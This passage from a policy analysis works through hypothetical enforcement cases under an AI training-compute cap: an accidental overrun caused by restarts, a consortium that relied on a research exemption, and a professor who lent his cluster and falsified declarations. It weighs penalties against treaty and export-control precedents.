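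The mistake is easy to make. Training software numbers each step, and after a crash it resumes counting from the last checkpoint. The group multiplied the final step number by the FLOP per step and got 9 × 10^23, exactly its authorized amount. But the chips had done many steps twice, so the run took about 63 days instead of 51. The group exceeded its authorization by 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 22 percent, and the Strict Threshold by 10 percent. The excess computing was worth about $500,000.

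An inspector who compared the model with the chip-hours would probably have missed this, because 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 63 days implies an ordinary 33 percent utilization, so the group's report was valuable. The authority can also test the explanation against the group's checkpoints. Eleven lost days over 63 failures come to a little more than four hours per failure, so the group must have saved a checkpoint about every nine hours. If its storage shows one every 24 minutes, as in the Apertus run, restarts would account for only about half a day, and the authority should ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the eleven days.

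The authority provisionally classifies the case as a good-faith overrun. It requests the restart logs and arranges an inspection, and the center blocks outgoing copies of the weights until the tests finish. A surprise freeze would add little because the group reported the overrun itself. If the logs support the group's account, the classification becomes final.

A nuclear treaty offers a precedent for tolerating such an overrun. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but designers could not predict a bomb's exact yield. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* records the American position that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations. Either side could demand consultations about them, and the United States would review each breach for signs of a general attempt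 to evade the cap. Scowcroft also told the American ambassador not to commit to any figure for how large a permitted breach could be.

Before that decision, Iklé had called the understanding "too loose" and asked for much tighter criteria (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, 1976). His objection applies more strongly to a training run, because the group could have checked its total every morning, while bomb designers learn the yield only when the device explodes. The authority should therefore record a violation, but it can borrow the treaty's review for a pattern of breaches.

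American export enforcement suggests two possible penalties. Indiana University sent fruit flies carrying part of the gene for ricin, a poison, to laboratories in 16 countries without obtaining licenses. The flies were never dangerous, and the university reported the 42 violations itself. BIS (2024) imposed no fine. It required training for administrators and two presentations to other institutions, and it issued a one-year suspended denial order.

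Princeton received a heavier penalty. It reported 37 unlicensed shipments of animal pathogens worth about $27,000, according to BIS's *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021). It paid $54,000 and had to complete an internal and an external audit. Half the value of the goods would have been about $13,500, a quarter of what Princeton paid. Officials may have been more worried about the pathogens than about the flies, but BIS's policy also changed in 2022, when it issued a memorandum on non-monetary penalties.

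Indiana's treatment is the better model for the safety group. The center has already charged the group's allocation for 140,000 H100-hours of repeated work that did not improve the model. The authority publishes a finding, imposes no fine, and has the group explain the error to other labs. Training could help too. The Daily Princetonian (2021) reports that Princeton discovered its violations, which went back more than four years, during a training session on export rules.

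The group keeps the model if tests show nothing unexpected. The surviving weights reflect 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, the amount the authority approved. For a year, the group's license requires its software to stop the run when the total, including repeated steps, reaches the cap, and to save a checkpoint at least every hour. With one failure a day, hourly checkpoints would reduce the repeated work to about 2 percent. Other labs learn that restarts count toward the cap and that reporting the mistake is safe.

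### A consortium that relied on a research exemption

A university consortium has trained a public-language model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and no approval, and it plans to publish the weights in a week. The assumptions in this case are:

- The model has 70 billion parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens. Apertus has the same dimensions, but it broke no compute limit, because none applied to it.
- Before training began, a university lawyer wrote a memo concluding that an exemption for scientific research covered the project. The authority's guidance mentioned research exemptions without defining them, and nobody asked.
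- The authority learns of the run from the launch announcement. The computing center is honest, and six partner universities can reach the checkpoints.

The consortium had no authorization, so the whole run counts as excess. The run is more than six times the Strict Threshold and worth about $15.8 million. The case is provisionally classed as a dispute over scope because the consortium worked openly.

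A public run of this size would be hard to hide from the operator. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the computing center's staff temporarily gave the Apertus project more machines to meet release deadlines. Its engineers also wrote custom code for one of the model's components. A consortium planning to deceive the authority would be unlikely to involve so many public employees.

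The authority should still freeze the project before it calls anyone. The earlier calculation would understate the danger here because it assumed only deliberate proliferators let weights escape, and this consortium will release them in good faith. If the model has a 5 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, publishing it has an expected cost of $5 million, while a freeze with an inspection costs about $100,000.

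The weights, a 140-gigabyte file, could also be copied out in about three seconds at full speed, since the center that trained Apertus has 400 gigabits per second of external bandwidth. The freeze has to cover the intermediate checkpoints too, because a late checkpoint would be nearly as useful as the final model. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Apertus team published its intermediate checkpoints along with its training code and data scripts.

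The operator may not know everything its users send out. Coles and colleagues report that large-scale web crawling from their center triggered alerts at outside internet providers because the traffic looked like an attack. So once the freeze is in place, the authority should order each partner university to hold its copies and report where they are.

Inspectors then test the consortium's claim that it believed it was exempt. The lawyer's memo is good evidence because it predates the run. The planned license could count against the claim, because a consortium that allowed commercial use, as the terms of *Apertus 1.5* do, would find it harder to argue that its project was only research.

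Universities do misjudge such exemptions. After the Princeton settlement, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Universities Beware Export Controls May Be Broader Than You Think* warned that the fundamental research exclusion in American export law does not cover everything a university does. Official advice can also change, as it did when BIS extended its controls to remote access to chips. The consortium relied on a vague rule, so it has a weaker excuse than a lab that followed advice officials later withdrew, but its case is still classified as a dispute over scope.

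The fine starts at the full value of the run, $15.8 million, because an announcement to the press is not a disclosure to the authority. The authority takes off 25 percent for a first violation and 40 percent for cooperation, which leaves about $5.5 million. It suspends the whole fine for three years, because public universities would have to pay it and the consortium is about to lose the use of its model.

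The authority cannot grant late approval, since it would have had to refuse the run beforehand. But deleting a $15.8 million model that may be harmless would be wasteful. The center seals the weights and allows supervised use for approved studies. The consortium may also apply to finish a shorter version from an early checkpoint. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, so the consortium could return to a checkpoint at about 2 trillion and use the remaining 0.4 trillion to finish training properly. That model would be weaker, but it could be legal to publish.

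The training recipe needs separate review. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that their choice of architecture and optimization method made training 30 to 40 percent more efficient in tests on small models. If the consortium found a similar improvement, publishing its method could help others get around the compute limit, even if the weights stay sealed. The consortium can release its language data and test results during the review.

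The consortium gets a one-year license that requires it to get a written ruling before relying on any exemption. The authority publishes a definition of the research exemption within two weeks. Other labs that had read the old guidance the same way have 90 days to report their runs without being fined.

### A professor who lent out his cluster

A professor with a license for 5 × 10^22 FLOP lets an outside company use his cluster, falsifies the declarations and hands over the resulting weights. The assumptions in this case are:

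- The department's cluster has 64 H100s, and the professor administers it himself. The university's central computing office controls the network.
- The company is in the same country. Its run lasted 90 days and produced a 14-billion-parameter model meant to break into computer systems.
- The professor declared 5 × 10^22 FLOP and no outside users. The university's compliance office signed the declaration without knowing it was false.
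- A doctoral student reports an unfamiliar account on the cluster.

The chips performed about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, all of it unauthorized because the license covered the professor's own project and not the company's. The excess is the same size as the safety group's and is also worth $500,000, but almost every later decision is different.

The authority first checks the declaration against the chip-hours. If the cluster had performed only 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, its utilization would have been about 10 percent. Such low utilization is suspicious, but bad code could explain it. The computing office then finds that a 28-gigabyte file, the right size for the model, went to an outside address two days after the run ended. The network log is independent of the professor's records. If these two signs are as informative as those in the earlier example, the probability of deliberate proliferation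 is about 86 percent, so the authority provisionally classifies the case as deliberate proliferation.

The authority can't ask the professor to freeze his own cluster, so it has the head of research computing cut the department's outside connection. Within minutes, officers with warrants enter the laboratory and the company's offices. The search of the company matters more because the company has the model. Investigators copy the students' unrelated files and return their machines within a week.

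Messages and payments at the company confirm the category. The professor and the managers who arranged the deal face prosecution. The company pays a $1 million fine, twice the value of the computing, and loses the model and any earnings from it. The professor is also barred from grants that pay for computing, although the authority should consider any prison sentence before adding to it. The university returns the company's payments but owes no fine, because its compliance office had no reason to doubt the declaration.

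A foreign company might be beyond the reach of the search and the fine, but a compute authority could still cut off its supply of chips with a list like BIS's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025, BIS said it might list foreign companies that trained models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries, if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

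The authority takes custody of every copy it finds, along with any models the company derived from them, and deletes them all after the trials and appeals. It also warns developers whose software the model can attack, because it can't prove that it has found every copy. It revokes the professor's license, and his students finish their work under another supervisor. Other labs at the university keep their licenses, but their computing offices must now list outside accounts. Ordinary work with companies can continue.

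### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Safety group | Consortium | Professor and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the whole run | 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the company's whole run |
| Provisional category | Good-faith overrun | Dispute over scope | Deliberate proliferation |
| Final category | Good-faith overrun | Dispute over scope | Deliberate proliferation |
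| Form of entry | Request for records, then an agreed inspection | Freeze at the center, then an inspection | Network cut, then raids on the laboratory and the company |
| Penalty | Published finding, no fine | $5.5 million fine, fully suspended | Prosecution; $1 million fine for the company |
| Model | The group keeps it after tests | Sealed, with supervised use; a shorter version may be possible | Custody, then deletion |
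| License | One year of conditions on counting and checkpoints | One year, with written rulings on exemptions | Revoked |
| Other labs | Learn that restarts count | Get a definition and 90 days to report | Must list outside accounts |

### Changing one fact in each case

**The safety group reports late.** Suppose the group found its error in March but said nothing until September, the day after the center asked for its restart logs. The original overrun was still in good faith, but the silence is a knowing violation. The group loses its credit for disclosure, so the fine rises from nothing to $500,000, the full value of the excess. If the chance of detection was 20 percent, staying silent had an expected cost of $100,000, while reporting in March would have cost nothing.

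The authority now freezes the project before inspecting, because the group has had six months to copy the weights. The group's license becomes probationary, with an outside auditor, and anyone who decided to hide the error faces a personal sanction. The group can still keep the model if the transfer logs show no unauthorized transfers, since the delay did not make the model more dangerous.

**The consortium has already published.** If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a freeze does very little to contain the model. The authority preserves the records, asks the repository to remove the files, and tests the model immediately so that it can warn anyone at risk. The consortium keeps its copy, because sealing it would only stop the people who built the model from using it. Everyone else may use the model too, but under the limit on post-training, nobody could legally train it on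 more than about 240 billion further tokens.

The category does not change, because the consortium believed the same thing as before, but the $5.5 million fine becomes payable. In the original case the consortium lost a $15.8 million model, and here it would lose nothing without the fine. The fine may still seem unfair, since the only difference between the cases is when the authority noticed, but if publication also canceled the penalty, labs would have a reason to publish as fast as they could.

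**The company deceived the professor.** Suppose it told him it was only running an existing medical model, and gave him false usage reports that he passed on. The authority would see the same log, transfer and false declaration, so it would still raid both places. It would learn of the deception only afterward, which is another reason to return the laboratory's machines quickly. The company's penalty and what happens to the weights would also stay the same.

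The professor's own category depends on what he noticed. American export rules offer a useful test of knowledge, although the remote-access rule applies it to chip suppliers and data centers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. According to National Law Review, an exporter must also resolve any refusal to provide information before going ahead, and must keep records of the data center's checks on its customers.

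If the company would not say what it was running and the professor let it continue for 90 days, he should count as a knowing violator. If he asked, received convincing documents and kept them, he made a good-faith mistake. In that case, the authority would drop the prosecution and the grant bar, and restore his license on condition that the computing office approved any outside user. He would still have broken the license by giving the company access, so the finding would stay on the register.

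### Where strict liability would decide differently

Under *strict liability*, a violator is responsible regardless of what it knew or intended. The authority in these cases already records violations this way and considers fault only when choosing the sanction. BIS did much the same with Princeton, which paid a penalty even though BIS, in its announcement, did not accuse anyone of intending to break the law. A stricter regime would also ignore fault when setting the penalty.

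The safety group would then owe $250,000, half the value of its excess, after reporting its own mistake. At a 20 percent chance of detection, hiding the error would have an expected cost of only $100,000, so the group would have a financial reason to stay quiet. The authority could fix this, without having to judge intent, by waiving fines for labs that promptly disclose overruns.

Under strict liability, the consortium would owe the full $15.8 million regardless of its legal memo. That is harsh, but strict liability is most justified in a case like this, because asking the authority would have taken only a letter and a few weeks, which is very little for a run of that size. Other universities would then be unlikely to rely on their own reading of an exemption.

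The outcome for the dishonest professor would be the same, because his intent was clear. The deceived professor could lose his license and owe $500,000 for a fraud he had tried to prevent. Some professors would respond by checking their partners more carefully, and others would refuse to work with companies.
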